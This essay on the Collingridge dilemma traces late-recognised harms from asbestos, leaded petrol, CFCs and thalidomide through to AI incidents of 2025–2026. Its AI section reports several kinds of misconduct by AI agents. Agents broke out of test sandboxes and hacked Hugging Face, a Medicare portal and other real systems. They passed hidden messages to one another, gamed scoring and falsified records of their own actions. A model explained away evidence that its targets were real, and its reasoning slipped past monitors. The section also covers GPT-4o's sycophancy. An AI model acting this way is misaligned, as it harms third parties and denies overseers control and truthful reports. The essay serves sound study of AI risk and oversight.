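The postponement gives companies a reason to release high-risk systems before the rules begin. The Act does not apply to most high-risk systems already on the market by then, unless somebody changes them significantly. A tool for screening job applicants that goes on sale before 2 December 2027 could therefore stay outside the Act indefinitely, as Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the law, told Soares. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, warned that the incentive is greatest for the riskiest systems, because the Act would impose the most obligations on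 them.

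## Technologies whose harms were recognised late

Even a fast regulator has to know what to regulate. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, wrote in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that by the time people know enough about a technology's harms to justify controlling it, control has become "costly and slow". This problem is known as the Collingridge dilemma.

One cause is *entrenchment*. The longer people use a technology, the more other things depend on it. Carmakers design engines for a particular fuel, refineries invest in producing it, and garages install tanks for it. Changing the fuel then means changing the engines, refineries and tanks too, and the companies that profit from the old fuel will resist.

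### Choosing what is easy to correct

Genus and Stirling write in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that many scholars cite the dilemma but few engage with Collingridge's remedies. Collingridge doubted that forecasts could solve the problem and recommended decisions that people can reverse. They should be able to notice a mistake soon and correct it quickly and cheaply. He also recommended keeping alternatives available to switch to.

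Suppose a country can build one large power station for 100 or ten small ones for 12 each. The large one is cheaper if all goes well. But if engineers find a dangerous flaw after building the first two small stations, the country has spent 24 instead of 100. Collingridge accepted the higher total cost in exchange for flexibility. He was wary of technologies with long construction times, very large units, heavy investment and specialised infrastructure.

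A race to develop a technology can entrench it before anybody has found its faults. Genus and Stirling describe Collingridge's concern that rivals put their effort into improving one design and stop looking for alternatives.

The dilemma is not always severe. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, points out that rich democracies have controlled many risks from new technologies, because even a new product usually does harm in familiar ways. The designers of a new engine can work out what it will emit, and scientists already know what most of those gases do. Delays are longer when the way a product does harm is itself new, as with the Los Angeles smog that a chemist traced to car exhaust in the 1950s. By this reasoning, fraud committed with AI should be easier to control than an AI system that escapes human control, which has no precedent.

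Nuclear power and aviation had a different advantage in that everyone could see a failure would be terrible. Engineers could not calculate every way a reactor or an airliner might fail, but they met little opposition to building in several layers of protection.

### Ignorance, neglect and suppression

People may correct a harm late because nobody knew about it (ignorance), because they did nothing after a credible warning (neglect), or because a company hid evidence or controlled the research (suppression). More testing helps against ignorance but does little about neglect, and a company that suppresses evidence can suppress test results too.

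The histories of four products show how these causes combine.

| Product | First commercial use | First credible warning | Accepted proof | Effective control | Main cause of delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asbestos | 1879 | 1898 | 1930 (lung scarring), 1955 (lung cancer), 1964 (mesothelioma) | 1999 (British ban) | Neglect, later suppression |
| Leaded petrol | 1923 | 1922 | 1970s | 1986 (United States), 2021 (worldwide) | Suppression |
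| CFCs | About 1930 | 1974 | 1985–88 | 1996 (rich countries) | Ignorance |
| Thalidomide | 1957 | 1961 (birth defects) | 1962 | 1961 (West Germany) | Ignorance |

### Asbestos

Large-scale asbestos mining began in Canada in 1879. In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that the dust was injuring workers' lungs and that its particles looked like jagged glass under a microscope. In 1906 a London doctor told a government inquiry about a patient who said he was the only survivor of the ten people in his workroom, but nobody checked the patient's claim. By 1918 North American insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers. In *Asbestos*, Gee and Greenberg treat these as early warnings that governments should have followed up.

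Bartrip's *Too little, too late?* (1998) argues that hindsight makes the early warnings about asbestos look stronger than they were. In the factory inspectors' report for 1899, asbestos took up less than six lines of 536 pages. Leading books on occupational disease did not mention it, and the British industry employed fewer than 4,000 people in 1921. Compelling evidence emerged only in the late 1920s, and the government then acted quickly, starting an inquiry in 1928 and introducing regulations in 1931.

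Bartrip's defence is much more convincing for the officials of 1900 than for their successors. The inquiry found scarred lungs in 66% of workers who had spent at least 20 years in the industry. Yet between 1931 and 1968 the authorities brought only two prosecutions under the new rules, which did not cover people who used asbestos products, such as insulation workers. In the 1950s the epidemiologist Richard Doll found that long-serving workers at Turner Brothers, a British asbestos company, had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer, and the company's directors tried to stop him from publishing.

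The harms of asbestos were recognised late partly because mesothelioma, a cancer it causes, appears on average about 40 years after exposure. Whenever evidence of harm emerged, companies could answer that the harm came from the dusty factories of the past and that conditions had since improved. Nobody could disprove this for another few decades. Healthy pensioners at a factory's annual party also made the work seem safe, because the workers it had killed were missing from the group.

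Waiting for certainty about the harms of asbestos increased the number of victims. Gee and Greenberg cite an estimate that the Netherlands would have avoided about 34,000 of an expected 52,600 victims if it had banned asbestos in 1965, soon after experts accepted the link with mesothelioma, instead of in 1993.

### Leaded petrol

In December 1921 researchers at General Motors found that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking. Several scientists warned the company before it began selling leaded petrol in February 1923, and the US Public Health Service asked whether it had considered the danger. Thomas Midgley, who led the research, replied that the company had given the question "very serious consideration" but had no experimental data.

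In October 1924 five workers at a New Jersey refinery died within about a week, some after violent hallucinations. Within weeks, New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales of leaded petrol, a product less than two years old.

The companies recovered by controlling the evidence. General Motors was paying the federal Bureau of Mines to test exhaust fumes on animals, under a contract that let the company control the results and the timing of their release. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, report that the Bureau agreed to write "ethyl" in place of "lead". The Bureau announced that the danger to the public was remote. Alice Hamilton, an expert on industrial poisons, objected that the researchers had kept the cages well ventilated and not let lead dust build up.

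The companies also claimed that no other additive would work. Kovarik (2005) reports in *ETHYL* that their own researchers had already found several that did, and that lead was cheap but not the best technically. At a government conference in May 1925, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public or the government noticed.

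Henderson was right. In 1926 the Public Health Service found no immediate threat to the public, and for decades almost all the research came from industry. Genus and Stirling mention the "Kehoe problem", in which a few experts dominate a field. Robert Kehoe, the leading authority on lead from the 1930s and the medical director of the company that made the additive, helped to set a threshold for safe exposure that turned out to be wrong.

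Kovarik reports that when companies went to court in 1974 to keep lead in petrol, none of the lawyers on either side knew about the warnings of the 1920s. The United States had begun to remove lead partly because it ruined catalytic converters, the devices that clean exhaust gases. As Americans used less leaded petrol after 1976, the lead in their blood fell, according to *Lead in petrol* (1990), a review in a World Health Organization journal. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

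### CFCs

Midgley also helped invent chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which went on sale around 1930 as coolants for refrigerators. They replaced gases that could poison people or catch fire, and they seemed almost perfectly safe because they hardly react with anything. That stability lets them drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation.

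Nobody in 1930 knew enough chemistry to foresee that CFCs would damage the ozone layer. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked this out in 1974, when CFCs were already in spray cans, refrigerators and foam worldwide. Of the four technologies, CFCs are the clearest case of a harm missed through ignorance.

Governments then acted faster than they had on asbestos. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, while the theory was still in dispute. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone layer over Antarctica thinned severely every spring. In September 1987, before scientists had established the cause of the thinning, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s.

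The Montreal Protocol was easy to correct in Collingridge's sense, because its members review the science regularly and can tighten the limits on gases it already covers without ratifying a new treaty. They tightened the limits within a few years, and rich countries stopped almost all production of CFCs by 1996. Every country has joined. Scientists expect ozone over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040, and over Antarctica by about 2066.

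Entrenchment was less of an obstacle than it might have been because only a few companies made CFCs, and those companies could sell the substitutes. Even so, DuPont, the largest producer, stopped looking for substitutes in the early 1980s, when regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed when it seemed likely again.

### Thalidomide

The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as an over-the-counter sedative in October 1957. In November 1961 Widukind Lenz, a children's doctor in Hamburg, told the company that the drug seemed to be causing severe birth defects. William McBride, a doctor in Australia, had independently begun to suspect the same. Grünenthal withdrew thalidomide within two weeks of hearing from Lenz, after the press had reported the suspicion. By then the drug had harmed more than 10,000 children, many of whom died in infancy.

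Drug companies did not have to test new medicines on pregnant animals, though some did. Rats and mice are much less sensitive to thalidomide than people are, so an ordinary test might have missed the danger. There was also some neglect, because Grünenthal, the drug's maker, had played down the nerve damage that doctors had been reporting in adults since 1959.

The United States largely escaped the harm done by thalidomide. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the drug for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), refused to approve it because she thought the evidence of its safety was poor and was worried by reports of nerve damage. She was still refusing when news of the birth defects arrived from Germany. She did not foresee the birth defects at first, but by insisting on good evidence of safety in general, she protected people from a harm that nobody had yet identified.

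### Warnings before wide use

The late-discovery argument assumes that people usually recognise a technology's harms only after it is widely used. This was true of CFCs and thalidomide, but not of leaded petrol, which scientists warned was dangerous before it was first sold. It is doubtful for asbestos, because the first warnings came while the industry was still small. People with the power to act on leaded petrol and asbestos did not accept the warnings, or did not act on them, until both were used on an enormous scale.

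The argument's second premise, that a widely used technology is hard to withdraw, is also much truer of some technologies than others. Thalidomide disappeared from German pharmacies within weeks because patients could take another sedative. After the first warnings, rich countries took 22 years to end CFC production, and Britain took about a century to withdraw asbestos.

A more accurate premise would be that societies often fail to act on a warning until the technology is widely used. This version is less fatalistic, because somebody often knows about the danger in time. But it also means that more research alone will not solve the problem. Many people already warn of an AI catastrophe, so it matters how often such warnings prove right.

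### The "Late lessons" reports

The chapters on asbestos and leaded petrol come from two collections of case studies, the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in 2001 and 2013. The first volume has fourteen cases, the earliest dating from reports of radiation injuries in 1896. Its twelve lessons include monitoring health and the environment over the long term, comparing a technology with its alternatives, keeping regulators independent, and acting when there are "reasonable grounds for concern". The second volume adds cases such as leaded petrol, mercury and tobacco smoke, and covers newer technologies, including mobile phones.

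Most of the cases in both volumes are failures to act on a warning. The editors of the first volume asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that proved unnecessary, but received none they considered suitable. In the second volume, Hansen and Tickner study such false alarms in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) published an earlier version in a journal as *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*.

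The researchers searched books, articles and websites for alleged false alarms and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They collected 88 cases, most of them from a handful of works by critics of regulation, and checked each one against scientific reviews. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk was not there.

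| Verdict | Cases | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The four false alarms have little in common. From 1977 American law required a cancer warning on saccharin, a sweetener that causes bladder cancer in rats through a process that does not seem to occur in people. The FDA withdrew permission for irradiated bacon in 1968 and approved no further uses of food irradiation until the 1980s, though later reviews found irradiated food safe to eat. In 1976 the US government vaccinated 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that did not happen. In 1971 it planned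 for extra maize planting because it wrongly expected a crop disease to return and destroy much of the harvest.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with missed dangers, and that fear of them should not prevent justified precautions. They found that the false alarms did mainly economic harm, though swine flu vaccination also led to some deaths. Some had useful side effects, such as better monitoring of disease.

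Only saccharin and food irradiation involved restrictions on a technology. In the swine flu case, the precaution was the mass use of a new vaccine, which was meant to protect people from one uncertain danger but exposed them to another.

### How many alarms were really false?

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomed the attempt to count false alarms but objected that the researchers had labelled many uncertain risks as real, for example by treating a regulator's deliberately cautious assumptions as facts or a statistical association as proof of a cause. Their list of real risks includes the flavouring monosodium glutamate, which the FDA regards as generally safe. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort some cases differently, but remain confident that few of the 88 were false alarms.

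The study also treats a case as unsettled until there is strong evidence of no harm, which is hard to obtain. Hansen and Tickner note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified only one substance as probably not causing cancer in people. The list has 4 false alarms, less than 5% of the total, but it would have 36, or 41%, if all 32 unsettled cases turned out to be false alarms.

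Newer evidence has made harm look less likely in one of the unsettled cases, mobile phones, and more likely in another, Teflon. A 2024 review for the World Health Organization found that mobile phones probably do not cause brain cancer, although the European Environment Agency had issued several warnings that they might. In 2023 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified PFOA, a chemical once used to make Teflon, as a cause of cancer in people.

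A bigger problem is that the study tests only part of what critics of precaution claim. They also object to excessive rules for small risks. The study counts small risks as real, so it never classes a rule against one as a false alarm, even if the rule costs far more than it is worth.

### Cases chosen because they went wrong

The European Environment Agency chose its case studies on the advice of editors and scientists, many of whom already knew that the cases had ended badly. This is a sensible way to learn how warnings go unheeded, but the cases cannot be used to estimate how often technologies cause harm or how often warnings are right.

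Suppose that 30 of 1,000 new technologies turn out to be seriously harmful, and that people gave early warnings about 20 of them. People also gave equally convincing warnings about 180 of the harmless ones. A historian who studies only the disasters finds that two thirds had early warnings, which makes the regulators look foolish. But a regulator at the time sees 200 warnings, of which only 10% are right.

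It may still be wise to act on all 200 warnings. If acting prevents the harm, it is worthwhile when the average harm is more than ten times the average cost of a restriction. That calculation requires the share of warnings that prove right, which the case studies do not provide. The comparison with 88 alleged false alarms does not provide it either, because nobody collected missed dangers and false alarms in the same way.

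Hansen and Tickner's argument is stronger because most of their cases came from people who wanted to show that regulation goes too far. If these critics could find only a few clear false alarms, they had probably exaggerated the problem. But critics can list only the cases they notice, and the losses caused by caution often go unseen.

### Wildavsky's case for trial and error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made those invisible costs the centre of *Searching for Safety* (1988). He argued that the same activity often brings both danger and safety. Joggers, for example, are more likely to have a heart attack while they run, but regular exercise lowers their overall risk, so a rule against jogging based only on its dangers would cause more deaths than it prevented.

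Wildavsky thought that society becomes safer mainly by trying things, finding out what goes wrong and correcting it. He argued that people cannot foresee most dangers, so requiring proof that a technology is safe before anyone uses it would block many good technologies and still miss some bad ones. It would also deprive society of the wealth and knowledge that help it recover from surprises. He accepted that prevention makes sense when people can predict a danger well and know a safe remedy.

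Medicine provides a good example of how caution can lead to deaths. After thalidomide, Congress required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe, and approvals slowed. In the 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell estimated that practolol, a heart drug available in Britain, could save 10,000 American lives a year. But practolol also damaged some patients' eyes, a harm its developers had missed, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. American caution had denied patients a useful drug but also protected them from this harm.

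The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* says that much of the opposition to precaution comes from companies that want to avoid short-term costs and scientists who demand very strong evidence. That may be true of many opponents, but it does not answer Wildavsky's argument about people who die for lack of a useful product. A better reply is that trial and error works only if people can see the error and trace it to its cause in time. Thalidomide's harm appeared within months of a pregnant woman taking it, while a worker who breathed asbestos might stay well for 40 years. Trial and error also fails when the first error does so much harm that people cannot try again.

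### Nuclear power and genetically modified crops

Critics of precaution often say that fear of nuclear power has killed more people than nuclear power itself. *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes about 35 early deaths and a projected 4,000 cancer deaths to the Chernobyl accident. Pollution from American coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010 alone. By these figures, replacing coal with reactors would have saved lives in the United States even with three accidents on the scale of Chernobyl every year.

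The comparison leaves out evacuations, abandoned land, nuclear waste and the spread of nuclear weapons. Hansen and Tickner also argue that financial problems did more than fear to stop the building of reactors. By late 1975, more than three years before the Three Mile Island accident, American utilities had postponed 122 of 191 planned or unfinished reactors, as borrowing became expensive and demand for electricity grew more slowly than expected. But safety rules also made reactors more expensive, so the two causes are hard to separate.

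Germany is a clearer case, because soon after the Fukushima accident of 2011 its government decided to close working reactors. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the closures led to about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly because power stations burned more coal. Nuclear accidents are a real danger, so the fear of them was not a false alarm by Hansen and Tickner's definition, but closing the reactors looks like a deadly overreaction.

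Genetically modified crops were among the study's unsettled cases. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found no good evidence that foods from the crops then on sale were riskier to eat than conventional ones. Golden Rice is the usual example of harm caused by caution. Scientists announced it in 2000 as a way to prevent vitamin A deficiency, which can blind and kill children. The Philippines approved it for planting only in 2021, and a court revoked the permission in 2024. The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that India had lost at least 1.4 million years of healthy life because of the delay.

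Regulation explains only part of that delay. The first version of the rice contained little of the nutrient that the body turns into vitamin A, and breeders later had trouble producing varieties that yielded as well as ordinary rice. The estimate also assumes that farmers would have grown the rice and families would have eaten it. But even a small fraction of 1.4 million years would be a serious loss, of a kind that a history of missed warnings leaves out.

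### A sample that would settle the question

As with institutional lag, measuring how often people discover harms late would require a list of technologies chosen in advance, such as every industrial chemical registered in a given year. Researchers would have to follow each one for decades, because some diseases take that long to appear. They would also need to estimate what people lost when a product was delayed or never arrived.

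To learn how often warnings are right, researchers would need a separate list of warnings, such as every danger that factory inspectors reported in a given decade. Experts who did not know the outcomes would then rate how convincing each warning was at the time. This would test Bartrip's objection directly by showing how many other brief warnings turned out to be wrong.

Nicholas Downing and colleagues (2017) followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. After approval, 71 of them, about a third, turned out to have a safety problem serious enough for a new official warning or a withdrawal. The first problem typically emerged about four years after approval. Companies withdrew only three of the drugs for safety reasons.

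Late discovery of harms is common among drugs, though most drugs avoid it, and doctors can usually manage the problem with a new warning. But these drugs went through years of trials before they were sold. Late discovery is probably more common among technologies that reach the public after much less testing, as AI models do.

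## AI harms discovered after release

Developers may test a new AI model for a few weeks, and it may then reach hundreds of millions of people within days. They find faults after release, which is consistent with the late-discovery argument, but some of the most serious incidents of 2026 involved models that were not yet on sale.

### A flattering update to ChatGPT

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update that made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, *sycophantic*, or too eager to please. The model flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

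*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks OpenAI ran before release: standard tests of skills such as mathematics, safety tests aimed mainly at malicious users, hands-on sessions with expert testers, and a trial with a small number of real users. None of the tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI thinks several changes that had each looked useful combined to cause it. One of them rewarded the model when users clicked thumbs-up. The trial also counted thumbs-up clicks, so a model that pleased people too much was likely to do well in it.

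Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while. The company released the update anyway because trial users liked it. By Sunday 27 April the sycophancy was obvious. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. The episode lasted five days. The harm it did is hard to measure because people who act on bad advice rarely report it to the company.

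### Chatbots and people in distress

Harm to vulnerable users took much longer to recognise. In May 2025, OpenAI was testing how its models answered questions about suicide. Its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but the checks before release did not yet include that work. People had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which OpenAI said had been much less common a year earlier.

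Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide in April 2025. In August his parents sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts over months of conversation. OpenAI denied responsibility for his death but acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Seven more lawsuits followed in November, four over suicides and three over delusions or breakdowns.

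The Canadian province of British Columbia is suing OpenAI over the use of its technology in connection with a 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. OpenAI has said that it banned the attacker's account in 2025 but did not alert the police at the time. The dispute is about what a company should do when it already has a warning.

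In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users showed explicit signs of possible suicidal planning in a given week, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that came to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. These figures don't measure how many people ChatGPT makes worse. Many would have been in distress anyway, and ChatGPT may have helped some of them. To measure its effect, researchers would have to follow similar people who do and do not use chatbots, which takes years.

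OpenAI added parental controls in September 2025 and trained newer models to respond better, but withdrawing GPT-4o was harder. When GPT-5 replaced it in August 2025, so many users protested that OpenAI brought the older model back for paying customers within days. OpenAI didn't remove it from ChatGPT until February 2026. People's affection for a product can entrench it, just as factories and fuel pumps can entrench a technology in Collingridge's account.

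### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Most of the agents ran on an internal model that OpenAI never intended to release.

The test was supposed to keep agents away from the internet and from one another. OpenAI had checked this barrier, but the agents got past it by combining previously unknown flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test. These made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed during the incident. The agents rarely gave up on a task that seemed impossible, and looked for ways to cheat instead.

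The first sign came on 12 May, when an agent in training left a message for other agents in a shared software store. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams noticed that agents were leaving such messages and accessing the internet, which was forbidden. In early July, the agents' activity crashed the store. The people who led the repair did not know about the messages or what they meant, so testing resumed and the agents soon set up a new message board. By 11 July, the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face announced a breach on 16 July, OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, and OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

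Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 joined the attack. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so they could fool the scoring system. Some had also learned to falsify records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small falsifications. Many agents recognised that the attack went beyond their task and joined it anyway, though OpenAI found others that refused.

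The investigation did not cover the earlier signs in training or OpenAI's response to them, so the only explanation of why the company missed those signs is its own. That account suggests neglect more than ignorance, because OpenAI had software that monitors agents' reasoning but was not running any such monitor on these tests. The company says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

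The agents obtained some private data and credentials from Hugging Face but did not affect OpenAI's customers. Amodei, who later called for pacing, considers the economic damage minimal but thinks a more capable group of equally misaligned agents could have caused a catastrophe.

### The Medicare breach

OpenAI later searched the records of billions of training and test runs for similar behaviour. It found that on 19 June an agent had broken into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was researching medical spending for an internal test and got around the portal's restrictions.

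Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from documents released to the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, up to 54 days after it happened. The company told Australia 29 days later by emailing an inbox meant for tips from the public. Staff opened the email a day and a half later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. The public learned of the breach on 24 September.

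OpenAI said it had spent the weeks before the email "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The agent had seen internal file names and unpublished statistics, but OpenAI found no sign that it had reached patients' records. The government's systems had not detected the breach, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that investigators will look into why.

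### Claude's attacks during security tests

Anthropic began checking its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models were supposed to attack fictional companies in a sealed simulation, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. Neither of the two victims Anthropic could initially reach had noticed the break-in.

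In the most damaging incident, Claude Opus 4.7 got into a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. The library hosting the package automatically removed it in less than an hour. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that it had missed in its first search. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

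Anthropic took longer to understand the incidents than to find them. In July it considered them closer to operational failures, because the models had said they believed they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models were also at fault. Mythos 5 had explained away strong evidence that its targets were real, and it usually carried on when researchers replayed the incident with clearer evidence. The audits before release had not alerted the company to misalignment this severe.

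| Case | Began | Developer recognised it | Delay | Outsiders learned of it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o update | 24 April 2025 | 27 April 2025 | 3 days | Within days |
| Hugging Face, first warning sign | 12 May 2026 | 19 July 2026 | 68 days | By 26 August 2026 |
| Hugging Face, break-in | 11 July 2026 | 19 July 2026 | 8 days | By 16 July 2026 (OpenAI's role: 21 July) |
| Medicare portal | 19 June 2026 | By 12 August 2026 | Up to 54 days | 10 September 2026 |
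| Claude, earliest of the first three | April 2026 | 24 July 2026 | About 3 months | 27 July 2026 |
| Claude, fourth incident | January 2026 | August 2026 | About 7 months | By 9 September 2026 |

The late-discovery argument usually rests on the premise that people recognise a technology's harms only after it is in wide use. The attacks by AI agents happened during testing, so the argument needs the broader premise that people may recognise harm only after a system has started to act, whether or not it has been released. Testing for longer before release is also a weaker remedy than it seems, because developers often remove a model's ordinary safeguards to find out what it can do, which makes the tests themselves dangerous unless the model is contained.

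### Why testing misses things

Some behaviour is so rare that tests will probably miss it. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in one conversation in 100,000. Testers who read 10,000 conversations have about a 10% chance of seeing it. But if 500 million people each have one conversation a week, the model will give such advice about 5,000 times a week. Anthropic's first search found attacks on real systems in six of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500.

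People also discover abilities that the developer did not know about. In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to a set of arithmetic problems, and the share solved by a version of GPT-3 that was already available to the public rose from 17.7% to 78.7%. Anyone who had tested the model without those words would have badly underestimated its ability.

A test result may not hold once somebody changes the model's tools or settings. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. Other changes can make a model more dangerous, such as connecting it to new tools or letting it work for days instead of minutes.

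Long tasks are especially hard to test quickly. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a 24-hour review that Anthropic introduced before using Claude Mythos Preview more widely inside the company. The most worrying behaviour appeared only after this review, while staff were using the model under monitoring.

Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. A model might behave well only when it seems to be under test, just as Volkswagen's cars met emissions limits only in the laboratory.

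The Claude incidents showed the opposite problem, in which a model behaves worse because it thinks its situation isn't real. In a simulated version of the software package incident, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, and in all of those runs it treated at least part of the situation as fake. Because it was right, the 82% rate is weak evidence of how often it would do harm in a situation it accepted as real. But in the original incident, it had persuaded itself that the real internet was a simulation. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems would have flagged only about 1% of its actions in that incident, because the model's written reasoning made them look harmless. When researchers removed the reasoning, the system flagged about half.

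Even when tests detect a possible problem, the developer may discount it. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which was trained to accept failure when it met a legitimate obstacle. The other version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within normal variation and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released that second version and now considers the choice a mistake. OpenAI had made a similar decision about GPT-4o, giving users' approval more weight than its testers' unease. Neither company blamed competition, but a developer in a race would find it especially hard to give up a clear commercial advantage because of weak evidence of a problem.

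### The evidence dilemma

Governments face a similar choice, which Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. AI improves quickly, but evidence about its risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

A law written in early 2025 might sensibly have required companies to test, before releasing a model, whether it could help someone make weapons. Such a law would have missed both the flattering update and the attack on Hugging Face. California's SB 53, signed later that year, does require developers to report critical safety incidents. But it generally counts a loss of control as critical only if it kills or injures someone, so an incident like the Medicare breach would probably not qualify. Waiting to legislate also had a drawback. Australia's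 government, which hopes to introduce a dedicated AI safety law in 2027, had to depend on OpenAI in 2026 to tell it about the breach.

Rules that require incident reports, outside investigations and monitoring could partly address the late discovery of harms. The evidence they produce is useful whichever danger turns out to be real, and governments can relax the rules if the evidence shows little harm. Such rules would not have prevented the first incident of a new kind, but they could have helped other companies learn from it sooner.

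### Is AI easier to correct than asbestos?

The same record can also be read as encouraging. OpenAI reversed the flattering update in five days, while Britain took about a century after the first warning to ban asbestos. The damage from the agents' attacks was small, and people or automatic defences stopped some of them. In a British government test, an agent created fake online identities to pressure the maintainer of a software project into accepting malicious code. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the maintainer refused.

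Companies also changed their behaviour afterwards. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models and now requires monitoring in many more tests. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, and on 31 August it lifted a pause on outside testing of unreleased models, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. These responses fit Wildavsky's view of how trial and error should work.

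Loss of control was a foreseen danger, unlike the effect of CFCs on the ozone layer. Alan Turing said in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control at some stage, and in 1960 Norbert Wiener warned about machines that pursue a purpose we did not really intend. Researchers had known for a decade that AI systems cheat to earn rewards. One early system, trained on a boat-racing game, kept circling to hit the same targets and never finished the race.

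This reading is right about faults that a developer can see and switch off. It is less reassuring that people foresaw the harms, since scientists also warned about leaded petrol before it went on sale, and OpenAI knew that its models cheated. The damage was small partly because of luck. One Claude model stopped its attack when it realised that its target was real, but when Anthropic re-ran the incident from earlier points, the model usually continued the attack.

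There may also be cases that nobody has found. Anthropic and OpenAI discovered most of these break-ins by searching their own records, after the victims had missed them. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the attack's investigators calls it a major warning shot and says it might be the last. Agents that already try to falsify their records may leave fewer traces as they become more capable.

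#### Models that nobody can recall

OpenAI could undo the GPT-4o update because every copy ran on computers it controlled. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. OpenAI and Anthropic found their incidents by searching records, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot search the records of copies that run on other people's computers. Users can also undo much of such a model's safety training with a modest amount of further training.

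In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model only to approved researchers. Somebody posted it online about a week later. Meta requested takedowns but could not retrieve the copies people had already downloaded.

Open release has some advantages for correcting faults. Outside researchers can examine the model and may find faults sooner, websites can stop hosting a dangerous version, and most users move to newer models. This may be enough for a fault that users dislike, but it will not help with an ability that criminals want, because criminals will keep the old version.

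Kapoor and Narayanan say that freely available models are at most a few months behind the best ones, and Anthropic took about seven months to find its January incident. An open model of similar ability could therefore have been available before Anthropic knew anything had gone wrong.

#### Slow harms and late disclosure

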